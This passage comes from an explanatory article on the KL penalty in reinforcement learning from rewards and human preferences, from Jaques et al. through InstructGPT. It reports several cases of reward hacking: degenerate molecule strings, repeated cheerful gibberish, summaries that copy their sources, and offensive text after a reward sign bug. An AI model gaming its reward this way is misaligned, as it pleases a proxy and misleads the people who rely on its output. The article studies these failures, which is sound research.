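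The listening test did not settle that question because it left out melodies from the network trained without a prior. In 192 ratings of pairs of melodies, listeners significantly preferred all three tutored models to the untuned network, and preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning. These ratings show that combining rules with data gave more pleasing melodies than data alone, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty. Ratings for Q-learning and Ψ-learning did not differ significantly, so listeners detected no gain from the entropy term. Neither the ratings nor the rule statistics measured the variety among a model's melodies, which is where the term should help most.

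The second task was to write molecules as strings of characters, such as CC(N)Cc1ccccc1 for amphetamine. The reward combined whether the string described a valid molecule, ease of synthesis, a measure of how the molecule divides between water and an oily solvent (logP), and a score for overall resemblance to known drugs (drug-likeness). Tuning raised the share of valid strings from 30.3% to 35.8% and average logP from 2.07 to 4.21. Ease of synthesis also improved, but the drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

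During development, Jaques and colleagues saw that the model could exploit the reward formula by repeatedly writing the one-letter molecule N, or by writing a long chain of carbon atoms with an unrealistically high logP. They added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for longer runs of carbon, but the final model still favoured simple, carbon-rich molecules. They explained that simple strings are more often valid and score well on two of the measures, and that carbon is highly likely under the starting model. A KL penalty penalizes outputs that are improbable under the starting model, so it offers little protection against an exploit built from probable pieces.

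Chemists arrived at a similar design in the same year. In *Molecular De Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Olivecrona et al. (2017) started with a network that generates molecules as text strings. They trained a copy of it so that the log probability it assigned to each string would match the original network's log probability plus a multiple of the string's score.

### Dialogue and the problem of recorded data

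Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same objective to chatbots. They put more than 40 dialogue models online and recorded 14,232 pairs of user input and model response. Users could vote on responses but seldom did, so the reward came mostly from what they wrote: positive sentiment, the number of words typed, the length of the conversation, and laughter, counted as occurrences of "ha". The reward also had terms for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to the user's message.

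All training used this fixed set of recordings, because Jaques and colleagues wanted to train and check the model before people used it. A chatbot that learns from live users can pick up offensive behaviour before anyone has tested it. But Q-learning on recorded data tends to overestimate the value of words. The network must estimate a value for each of 20,000 possible next words, including words that never occur in a similar context in the recordings. These estimates are partly noise, and taking the maximum favours those that are too high. If 1,000 words all have a true value of zero and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will typically be about 3.2.

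In live training, the policy would try the overrated word, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate. Recorded data provides no such correction, and the error spreads to earlier words because each target includes an estimate of later values. The penalty for leaving the starting model limits the damage. This penalty is many nats for a word to which the starting model assigns a very low probability, so a baseless high estimate is less likely to make the policy choose that word, and the policy stays closer to the language that the recordings cover.

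Ninety people then chatted with the new models and rated them on five qualities, each from 1 to 7. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with 45,179 recorded pairs, a revised set of rewards and 80 raters. The table gives the sums of the five ratings.

| Model | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.03 |
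| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning with cautious estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Batch Constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The cautious estimates came from running the network several times with different parts switched off and keeping the lowest value, which alone did little for the ratings. Batch Constrained Q-learning, which draws candidate words from the starting model and picks the one with the highest estimated value, also did poorly, although it used the same starting model as the penalised versions. In those versions, the penalty acts on the values themselves. Jaques and colleagues explained that the Q-network in Batch Constrained Q-learning still drifts during training, until its estimates for ordinary language become unrealistic and it chooses badly among sensible candidates.

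Unlike the melody study, this one had people judge models with and without the penalty, and the penalised models did better in both years. In sample conversations, the chatbot trained without a penalty asked a question every turn and filled all 30 available tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised model wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Two faults could explain the garbled questions. The value estimates may have been wrong for phrases missing from the recordings, or they may have been right and the reward at fault, since it gave half a point for a question word and another half for a question mark. The experiment does not distinguish between these faults, and only the first is specific to learning from recorded data.

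The penalised models still compared badly with the starting model. In 2019 they drew more positive reactions from users but earned no better quality ratings. In 2020 they again drew more positive reactions, yet their total ratings were about four to five points lower than the starting model's. This looks like over-optimisation despite the penalty. Diversity fell most, from a rating of 4.05 to 2.65 with Q-learning and 2.30 with Ψ-learning. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the small dataset had led the models to concentrate on a few kinds of conversation that scored highly on the computed rewards in the recordings. Such narrowing raises the reverse KL penalty only moderately, even though reverse KL includes an entropy term. When they trained models on single rewards, a reward for avoiding repetition gave the best result, 15.48, recovering most of the loss with the penalty still in place.

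Hand-written rewards make failures like these easy to trace because anyone can read the rule that rewards a question mark, whereas a reward model's faults are hidden in its parameters. Small networks also take little compute to train, so it is easier to compare several learning rules over long runs. The size of the effects is harder to generalize to large language models, which have more knowledge to lose but also estimate much better which texts are realistic. When Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty from the 2017 and 2019 studies for GPT-2, they trained on newly generated texts, so the policy received a score for whatever it wrote. But that score came from a reward model and could be as unreliable on unfamiliar text as the chatbots' value estimates had been.

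## The 2019 experiments with human preferences

Ziegler and colleagues combined a large pretrained language model, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and the KL penalty toward the starting model. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons, but mostly for Atari games and simulated robots. The method had become popular by the time *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) cited the study first among those that used it.

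### Four tasks and their starting models

In the two style tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labelers chose the most "positive and happy" continuation for one task and the most "vividly descriptive" for the other. The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in up to 75 tokens.

The experiments on all four tasks used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In most of them, the model had no supervised training on the task before reinforcement learning. For the style tasks, the team first trained GPT-2 by likelihood on BookCorpus, a collection of books. This trained it to continue stories, but without examples chosen for happiness or vividness. For the summaries, they used the pretrained model as it was and added "TL;DR:" after the text, which Reddit users often write before a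 short summary of a long post. Only one variant was trained on human-written summaries before reinforcement learning.

The team also made each starting model less random by dividing the scores from which it computes token probabilities by a temperature of 0.7, or 0.5 for news. At 0.5, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. The KL penalty used this sharper model as π₀, so it did not penalize the policy for being sharper than the original GPT-2. When Huang, Liu and von Werra rebuilt the code for Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), they found in an informal test that leaving out the temperature made the KL rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

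### From human choices to a trained policy

Labelers hired through the company Scale AI chose the best of four texts for each prompt, and a copy of the starting model learned to predict their choices. This reward model was trained for only one pass over the labels, because more passes over so few examples would have caused overfitting.

The policy and the reward model started as separate copies of the same language model. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to use one network for both, hoping that a reward model that learned alongside the policy would be harder to exploit. The attempts failed because there were at most 60,000 human choices to train the reward model but 2 million episodes to train the policy, each consisting of one prompt and one generated text. Keeping the shared network good at predicting choices would have required training on the same choices many times.

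PPO processed the 2 million episodes in about 2,000 batches of 1,024 texts for the style tasks and about 3,900 batches of 512 for summaries. A reward model trained on 5,000 human labels, a common number for the style tasks, scored 400 policy texts per label. Any mistake in its scores could therefore influence the policy many times.

The program also enforced a rough length limit. A continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, as did a summary without a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The team had rescaled the reward model's scores, so −1 was one standard deviation below the average for texts from the starting model.

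The team collected labels in two ways. In offline collection, labelers saw only texts from the starting model, and the reward model stayed fixed while the policy trained. In online collection, they also judged texts from the policy as it changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. If N₀ labels existed at the start and N was the planned total, the number required after a fraction f of the episodes was

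N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − f)²)

The program had requested three quarters of the additional labels by halfway through the run. Collecting labels during training was meant to keep the reward model accurate on the kinds of text the policy had begun to generate.

### Three purposes for one penalty

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for subtracting β log(π/π₀) from the reward. One is that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, because it contains the same entropy term used in Jaques and colleagues' melody experiments.

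They also wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. With offline labels, the reward model is trained only on texts the starting model wrote. If the starting model would almost never write a text, the labelled data contain little like it, and the reward model's score for it is an extrapolation. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the labelled texts. Online collection adds labels for texts the current policy writes, and a training run can use both methods.

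The last purpose applied only to the style tasks, where the penalty was part of the task definition. The team asked labelers to judge happiness or physical detail, and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and relevant to the story. Even a reward model that predicted every style judgement correctly would largely fail to measure coherence and relevance, so these had to come from the starting model.

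This distinction affects when a developer can drop the penalty. If the penalty serves only to keep the policy near labelled texts, a more accurate reward model or fresh labels can replace it. If it stands in for a quality missing from the reward, improving the existing reward is not enough, and the developer would have to add that quality too.

### A controller for the coefficient

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

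e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

Hugging Face lists a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats for the style tasks in the published code. Suppose the measured KL is 9 nats. That is 50% above the target, so the error would be 0.5, but the limit reduces it to 0.2. The controller then multiplies β by 1.02, raising it to 0.153, which penalizes drift slightly more in the next batch of texts. If the KL is instead 5.7 nats, the error is −0.05 and β falls by half a percent, to about 0.149.

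Because β can rise by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. One unusual batch therefore can't change the penalty much, but β can still double well within a run of 2,000 batches. Lambert describes a precursor in the original PPO paper, a variant that doubled or halved the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, includes the 2019 controller in its reinforcement learning tools.

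With a fixed β, the policy stops drifting from the starting model when the penalty for another nat of KL exceeds the reward it would gain. If there is a KL target instead, the controller lowers β whenever the KL is below the target, which encourages the policy to drift all the way to it. The scale of the reward then matters much less, since β adapts to it.

The team set the KL target at 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness. Over 24 tokens, these targets average 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. For summaries, they fixed β at 0.1 on news and 0.03 on Reddit posts. At these values, a gain of one standard deviation in the reward model's score offsets 10 nats of KL divergence on news and 33 on Reddit.

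### A sentiment task with a known reward

Before relying on people, Ziegler and colleagues tested the procedure with an artificial labeler whose preferences they knew exactly. They trained a small Transformer to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The reward for a text was the model's log odds that it was positive. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log odds of 2 mean 88%. The artificial labeler always chose the continuation with the highest reward.

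The team could therefore compare a policy trained on a learned reward model with one trained directly on the classifier. These runs used a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a KL target of 8 nats and five random seeds. With 20,000 to 60,000 artificial choices, the policy trained on the learned reward model reached nearly the same classifier score as the one trained directly. Learning the reward from comparisons thus lost little in this task, although a classifier's choices are far more consistent than people's.

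A known reward also made it possible to estimate the best score that any policy could reach at a given KL. For a fixed β, the best policy has the form

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's strength, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At β = 1, a two-point advantage in reward multiplies a text's relative probability by about 7.4. The team estimated this policy's average reward without training a network, by sampling many continuations from the starting model and weighting each by e^(r/β).

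The resulting curve of reward against KL rises, so a policy allowed to move further from the starting model can score higher, but the team observed that its text became less natural. After 2 million episodes, PPO fell clearly short of the estimated optimum, and much longer training closed most of the gap. The main experiments also used 2 million episodes, so their policies may have gained less reward than was possible at the same KL from the starting model.

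At larger divergences, PPO's reward kept rising, but the team could no longer estimate the optimum because doing so required too many samples. For example, a policy that writes only the best one in 22,000 of the starting model's texts has a KL of 10 nats, so a sampling program would need tens of thousands of continuations per prompt to find even a few such texts.

This curve shows how much KL divergence, in nats, is needed to reach a given classifier score. It cannot show the KL at which further training starts to reduce quality, because the classifier score was both the reward and the only outcome plotted. Finding that point requires a separate measure of quality, which later experiments on over-optimisation provided.

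### Training without the penalty

The team also trained policies on the sentiment classifier with no KL penalty. One produced the same string for every printed prompt: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The prompts included a love scene, a quarrel about a dress and a conversation about an exploded aircraft. The policy's average score was about +8.0, so the classifier rated these strings as 99.97% likely to be positive.

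Another policy was trained with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, with a target of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is 1.25 nats per token, about as much randomness as an even choice among three or four tokens. Its outputs varied, but they drew on a small set of words and fragments such as "instantly", "tightly", "prisingly" and the name Liam. They were just as incoherent and scored about the same.

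The comparison separates two of the stated purposes of the KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards variety in any kind of text, so a policy can earn it by varying the order of cheerful words. The KL penalty also lowers the reward for each token to which the starting model assigns low probability, which would have included nearly every word in these strings.

The classifier was trained on real reviews, so it had not learned to give such strings low scores. The result is strong evidence that this reward, optimised for this long, needed some restraint besides randomness. It does not show whether a shorter run or a restraint other than the KL penalty would have been enough, or how a reward model trained on human choices would have performed. All the printed samples from policies trained without the penalty used the sentiment classifier as the reward, and the human evaluations compared only models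 trained with the penalty or without reinforcement learning.

### Style: large gains from 5,000 choices

To compare two models on the style tasks, the team took 1,024 book excerpts and, for each one, asked three labelers to choose among four continuations, two from each model. A model won an excerpt if the majority preferred one of its continuations. The policy trained on the review classifier used no human labels.

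| 5,000 offline labels compared with | Positive sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| A policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | – |
| 20,000 offline labels | 48% | 47% |
| 5,000 online labels | 50% | 48% |

The percentages show how often labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 offline labels. Using four times as many labels or collecting them online brought almost no improvement. In a typical example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model continued with an ordinary greeting, while the trained policy had the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them. The trained policy's sentence is fluent and fits the scene, which the team had relied on the KL penalty to ensure.

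The 77% win over the policy trained on the review classifier has a different cause, which is the source of the reward. The classifier judged whether a product review was favourable, and that is only loosely related to what makes a moment in a story happy. A better reward source improved the result a great deal, even though the penalty restrained both policies.

These figures come from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the reward models, a kind of evaluation that Ziegler and colleagues called perilous. A high score confirms that the policy learned to please these labelers, but not that the labelers applied the standard the researchers had in mind. The labelers' standard seemed to match the researchers' well enough on the style tasks, but it did not on the summaries.

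### Summaries: the policy learned to copy

The summarisation results looked even better. With 60,000 online labels, the policy beat the human-written reference summaries on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found this worrying, and an analysis of the texts showed that the policy scored so well because it had become what they called a "smart copier", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source.

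In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Reddit and the second is for news. The researchers themselves judged accuracy on 30 texts from each dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The copying figures are calculated from OpenAI's published shares of new sentences.

| Summaries | Sentences copied whole | Accurate, out of 30 | Labelers preferred the 60,000-label policy |
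|---|---|---|---|
| The 60,000-label policy | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 | – |
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% / 8% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 3% / 16% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then 60,000 labels | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |
| First three sentences of the source | 100% / 100% | – | 45% / 40% |
| Human reference | 1% / 3% | – | 96% / 84% |

The only opponent in the table that beat the policy was a program that copied the first three sentences, without any learning. The policy was somewhat more selective. It began with the first three words of the source in 28% of Reddit summaries and 78% of news summaries, but in only 0.2% and 1.4% when the source opened with an uninformative greeting or label. The untuned model also avoided such openings, so the researchers could not conclude that the reward model had learned to recognise them.

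Copying helped keep summaries accurate, because a sentence taken directly from an article usually remains true. The models that paraphrased did it badly, often swapping names or combining several sentences into a false one. The instructions told labelers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying as a fault. When the untuned model happened to copy, its summaries were accurate, so the labelers' choices reinforced copying.

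Labelers preferred copied sentences to the human references, although the researchers, according to OpenAI, considered the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain the preference. The researchers suspected that labelers, who wanted to work quickly, had adopted a simple rule of selecting summaries that copied. Recognising a sentence from the article takes far less time than checking a paraphrase against it.

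The agreement rates loosely fit this suspicion. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same text out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a researcher and a labeler and 61% for two researchers. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. On the sentiment task, by contrast, labelers agreed slightly more often with the researchers than with one another. The labelers of summaries may therefore have shared a standard that the researchers did not, but the estimates involving researchers have margins of error of about five points.

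If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the labelers preferred, and the error lay in their choices. Staying in the range where the reward model predicts those choices correctly does not protect against this kind of error, because the labelers misjudged the summaries.

The penalty also did little to discourage copying, since the starting model already copied occasionally. A rough estimate treats each sentence as a separate choice between copying and writing something new. Raising the share of copied sentences from 8% to 98%, as happened on news, then adds about 2.3 nats of KL divergence per sentence. At β = 0.1, that lowers the reward by 0.23 points, less than a quarter of a standard deviation in the reward model's scores. For Reddit posts, the shift from 4% to 71% adds about 1.7 nats, which lowers the reward by only 0.05 points at β = 0.03. The estimate leaves out the choice of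 which sentence to copy.

The starting model made a large difference. When reinforcement learning began from a model trained on human-written summaries and used the same number of labels, the policy copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news. It also had the highest average ROUGE score of the trained models on both datasets. But its summaries were much less accurate than those of the copying policy, which labelers usually preferred.

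This contrast helps explain why the penalty worked better on the style tasks. A GPT-2 trained on books already continued stories coherently, so staying close to it preserved a skill the task required. The untuned GPT-2 wrote accurate summaries for only 6 of 30 sources in each dataset. Staying close to that model could preserve fluent English, but the tuned model had to learn to summarise from the reward.

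### Online labels and their cost

Collecting labels online appeared to matter for summaries, although it had made no difference to style. Labelers preferred the policy trained with online labels to one trained with the same number of offline labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Training used the KL penalty for both policies, so the penalty alone did not compensate for a reward model trained only on the starting model's texts.

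The size of the advantage is uncertain. Training runs varied considerably, and the team could not repeat each one with human evaluation. Some comparisons suggest that the results are very noisy. On Reddit, for example, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of posts.

Online collection also made the labels harder to check. Scale typically had to return answers within about 30 minutes, and by the time it identified a careless labeler, the reward model had already trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers often discovered a decline in label quality only after a run had ended, and they believed this had allowed the preference for copying to go unnoticed. For later work, they planned to collect labels in large batches and train the policy against a fixed reward model between batches.

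Hugging Face's reproduction matched the original code's learning curves for the style tasks almost exactly, even though the team had to substitute similar datasets for parts of the original data that had been lost. Summarisation was harder to reproduce. A run took almost four days, and although the reward rose, the policy did not show the copying behaviour and seemed to overfit in some other way. The copying may therefore depend on details of the original labels and training.

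### A reversed reward with the penalty intact

In one run, a bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the policy trained toward whatever the labelers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues noted that such an error normally leads to gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, which continued to pull the policy toward natural language.

The two errors probably cancelled for the penalty. If a program reverses the whole training reward, r − β log(π/π₀), the policy gains from low scores and also from drifting away from the starting model, so its language falls apart. Reversing the penalty term once more restores the charge for drift:

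−r − β log(π/π₀)

This objective rewards text that is likely under the starting model but that labelers would rate as terrible. Labelers had instructions to treat offensive text as the worst possible answer, so the policy quickly learned to write only offensive text, even when the prompt was innocent.

The penalty kept the text fluent in this run, as designed, but had no effect on whether the reward function rewarded the right behavior. Fluency also made the problem harder to notice, because a simple automatic check can detect gibberish, while someone has to read fluent text to discover that its content is wrong.

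The labelers read these texts while the researchers slept, but they could not stop the run, and the researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished. The researchers suggested giving every labeler a way to stop training, an idea borrowed from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the production line.

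## Human-preference training from 2020 to 2023, when the penalty became standard

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues carried out the 2019 study's plan to collect labels in large batches instead of during training. Six of the nine authors had worked on that study. They trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and worked much more closely with their labelers than the 2019 team had. When comparing pairs of summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

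### A starting model trained on human examples

The most important change for the KL penalty was the starting model. Most of the 2019 policies started from a GPT-2 with no supervised training on the task. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, taken from a filtered set of about 123,000. They used the fine-tuned model to initialize both the policy and the reward model, and kept a frozen copy as the reference for the penalty. The fine-tuned model also generated the first summaries for labelers to compare.

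Which behavior the penalty preserves depends on the starting model. A pretrained model continues text as a web page would, which is often not what a user wants. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more instructions for stories. A penalty toward GPT-3 would discourage the policy from beginning the story. If the starting model has already learned from examples to carry out instructions, beginning the story incurs almost no penalty, and the policy is instead discouraged from going back to writing more instructions.

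If the starting model follows an instruction in one sample out of 100, a policy trained to always follow it has a KL divergence from the starting model of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the starting model already follows the instruction half the time, the minimum is 0.69 nats. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduces the penalty for learning the wanted behaviour. However, the frozen model then also has any faults of the human examples, and the penalty cannot restore skills that the frozen model lost during fine-tuning.

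Stiennon and colleagues repeated two of the three reasons given for the penalty in 2019. They wrote that it acts as an entropy bonus, which guards against collapse onto one kind of output, and that it keeps outputs close to texts the reward model had seen. They left out the third reason, that the penalty supplies a quality missing from the reward. Their labelers judged summaries as a whole, including how clearly they read, so the reward already covered coherence.

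The copying that had spoiled the 2019 summaries did not return. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's sequence of word pairs also appeared in the post. After reinforcement learning, the share fell from 48.9% to 46.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%, for the smaller one. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries after reinforcement learning to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The study changed the starting model, the model size and the labeling process together, so its results do not isolate the effect of each.

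### Optimising harder against one reward model

The main runs used β = 0.05. For their test of over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of the reward model and varied β. They published these settings for three of the 1.3-billion-parameter policies:

| Coefficient β | KL divergence from the starting model, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
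| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the coefficient increased the divergence fivefold. Labelers compared summaries from policies across a wider range of divergences with the human references. Their judgments provided a measure of quality separate from the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment curve had lacked, and revealed a decline in quality that the reward model's scores did not show.

The most heavily optimised policy with published samples was 250 nats from the starting model. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is five nats per token, which means the policy made each token, on geometric average, about 150 times as likely as the starting model did. One user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Summaries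 of posts about a broken fridge and a difficult roommate used the same formula, with "negatively effecting" in the middle and "pls halp" at the end. The summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts said, unlike the strings of cheerful words that the 2019 policy produced without a penalty.

This is good evidence that a penalty can be too weak for a given reward model and length of training. It does not show that a KL penalty is the best way to limit optimisation, because β was the only control the experiment varied.

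Stiennon and colleagues' tests of best-of-N sampling bear on that question. In this method, the supervised model writes N summaries, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. There is no reinforcement learning and no penalty. The KL divergence from the supervised model follows from N alone:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the supervised model is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 5.2 nats for N = 512. At the same average reward, people judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. The divergence at which quality begins to fall therefore depends on the optimisation method, and a safe limit for one method may be wrong for another. But best-of-N is a mild form of optimisation, so the comparison provides little evidence about policies hundreds of nats away.

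New labels also extended the range in which the reward model was reliable. The final reward model's training data included more than 8,000 comparisons in which both summaries came from the policies at 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, again trained with β = 0.05, ended 18.0 nats from its starting model, within the range these comparisons covered. The penalty and the new labels both helped keep the policy's summaries within the range the reward model could score reliably, and the study did not separate their effects.

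Another measurement compared the starting model's probabilities with labelers' preferences. For pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labelers chose the one with the higher probability under the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model 62% of the time. For pairs from the larger policy trained on human feedback, the figure was 47%, slightly below chance, while the larger reward model still matched the labelers' choices 62% of the time. This is not a direct test of the KL penalty, which depends on the ratio between two models' probabilities. But it suggests that, among the trained policy's summaries, those with higher probability under the starting model were no better than the rest.

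### InstructGPT and the loss of other skills

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any task that OpenAI's customers gave a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called them InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, and the reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 customer prompts. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

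The policies started from GPT-3 fine-tuned for two passes over the human examples, with 10% pretraining text mixed into the data. The penalty was measured against a frozen copy of this starting model. Ouyang and colleagues set β = 0.02, and the only reason they gave for the penalty was to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model.

This first version, which they called PPO, lost some of GPT-3's skills. They therefore tried a second version, PPO-ptx, with an additional term in the objective:

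E[r − β log(π/π₀)] + γ · E[log π(x)]

The first average is over the policy's answers to customer prompts, and the second is over texts x from GPT-3's original training data. With γ = 27.8, every update also trained the model to predict pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for each answer the policy wrote. The second term is a likelihood term like the ones in the translation and summary experiments, but it needs no reference answer to the prompt because the text can be about anything.

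The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt includes worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and the DROP questions often require counting or comparing numbers. Scores on both measure word overlap with the correct answer. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a description.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
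|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, % correct | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With the KL penalty at its normal strength, scores still fell by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Some of the translation loss was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model in the table was trained for longer than the one the policies started from, so the difference between those columns only approximates the loss caused by reinforcement learning.

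Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger penalty as a remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed the pretraining term and raised β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the normal value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. They used the original GPT-3 as the frozen model, so damage from supervised fine-tuning cannot explain the failure. They reported similar results when they used the fine-tuned model as the frozen model instead.

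Pretraining text worked much better. On the same small model, γ values of about 20 or more restored both scores with only a small loss of reward, and the exact value hardly affected the human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to keeping the skills.

The likely explanation is that the two terms apply to different text. The penalty compares the two models only on the policy's answers to customer prompts. About 46% of the customer prompts used for the reward model were requests to generate text, and less than 3% were questions to be answered from a supplied passage; the prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix. A policy can therefore stay close to the frozen model on stories and advertisements while an update to the shared parameters damages its reading comprehension. The pretraining term applies to text that covers a much wider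 range of situations.

Even with the pretraining term, the small model's scores on SQuADv2 and DROP began above GPT-3's but ended slightly below when the team doubled training to 512,000 answers. The term may have preserved some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the smallest GPT-3 answered 31% truthfully when the prompt contained a few sample questions and answers. PPO raised this to 55%, but PPO-ptx scored only 30%. At 175 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, with 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx.

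### Human ratings with and without the penalty

The penalty still helped when pretraining text was mixed into training. Ouyang and colleagues varied β in this setup and asked people to rate the answers. Ratings were poor at β = 0 and at β = 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02. This is the InstructGPT study's most direct evidence for keeping the penalty, because it includes a run without one and relies on human ratings.

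The result applies to a learned reward model and to the training length the team used. A run without the penalty might have received better ratings if the team had stopped it earlier or collected new labels along the way. The average rating also doesn't show why the answers got worse. Over-optimisation is the natural explanation, and the one the team had in mind when it added the penalty, but other kinds of damage could also have lowered the rating.

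The best values of β for InstructGPT were lower than the 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues had used, but the total penalty could still be larger because InstructGPT's texts were much longer and the KL divergence adds up over tokens. Both teams trained the reward model so that a one-point difference meant the same odds of a labeler preferring one text to another, so the penalties can be compared in points of reward. At 0.1 nats per token, a 48-token summary has a total divergence of 4.8 nats and a penalty of 0.24 points at β = 0.05. A 300-token answer has a total divergence of 30 nats and a penalty of 0.6 points at β = 0.02.

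### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. If the first 4 nats of divergence add one point of reward, a second point requires a total of 16 nats and a third requires 36.

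Near the start of training, the gain in reward should grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum when the trained model and the starting model are identical, so it grows with the square of a small change in the parameters. The reward usually grows in direct proportion to the change. Doubling a small change therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence. This argument does not guarantee that the pattern will continue over a long run, so the measurement provides new information.

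The relation also helps to show what β does. If the gain in reward is c√KL, where c is a constant for the model and the task, an additional nat adds about c/(2√KL) points. The policy stops gaining when this equals β, which happens at

KL = (c/2β)²

Halving β should therefore quadruple the final divergence. In Stiennon and colleagues' runs, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, which is close for such a simple calculation.

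Under the same formula, a KL penalty can be present in the code and have almost no effect. At β = 0.001, a policy that has moved 100 nats from the starting model loses only 0.1 points of reward. Training may end long before the policy moves far enough for such a penalty to stop it, in which case the length of training and the size of the updates determine how far the policy moves. Readers therefore need the coefficient, the scale of the reward and the final divergence to judge how much effect a reported KL penalty had.

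The reward in this relation is the reward model's score, so the curve cannot show when the answers stop improving in people's judgment. Later experiments, in which the true reward was known, fitted one curve to the true reward and another to the reward model's score.

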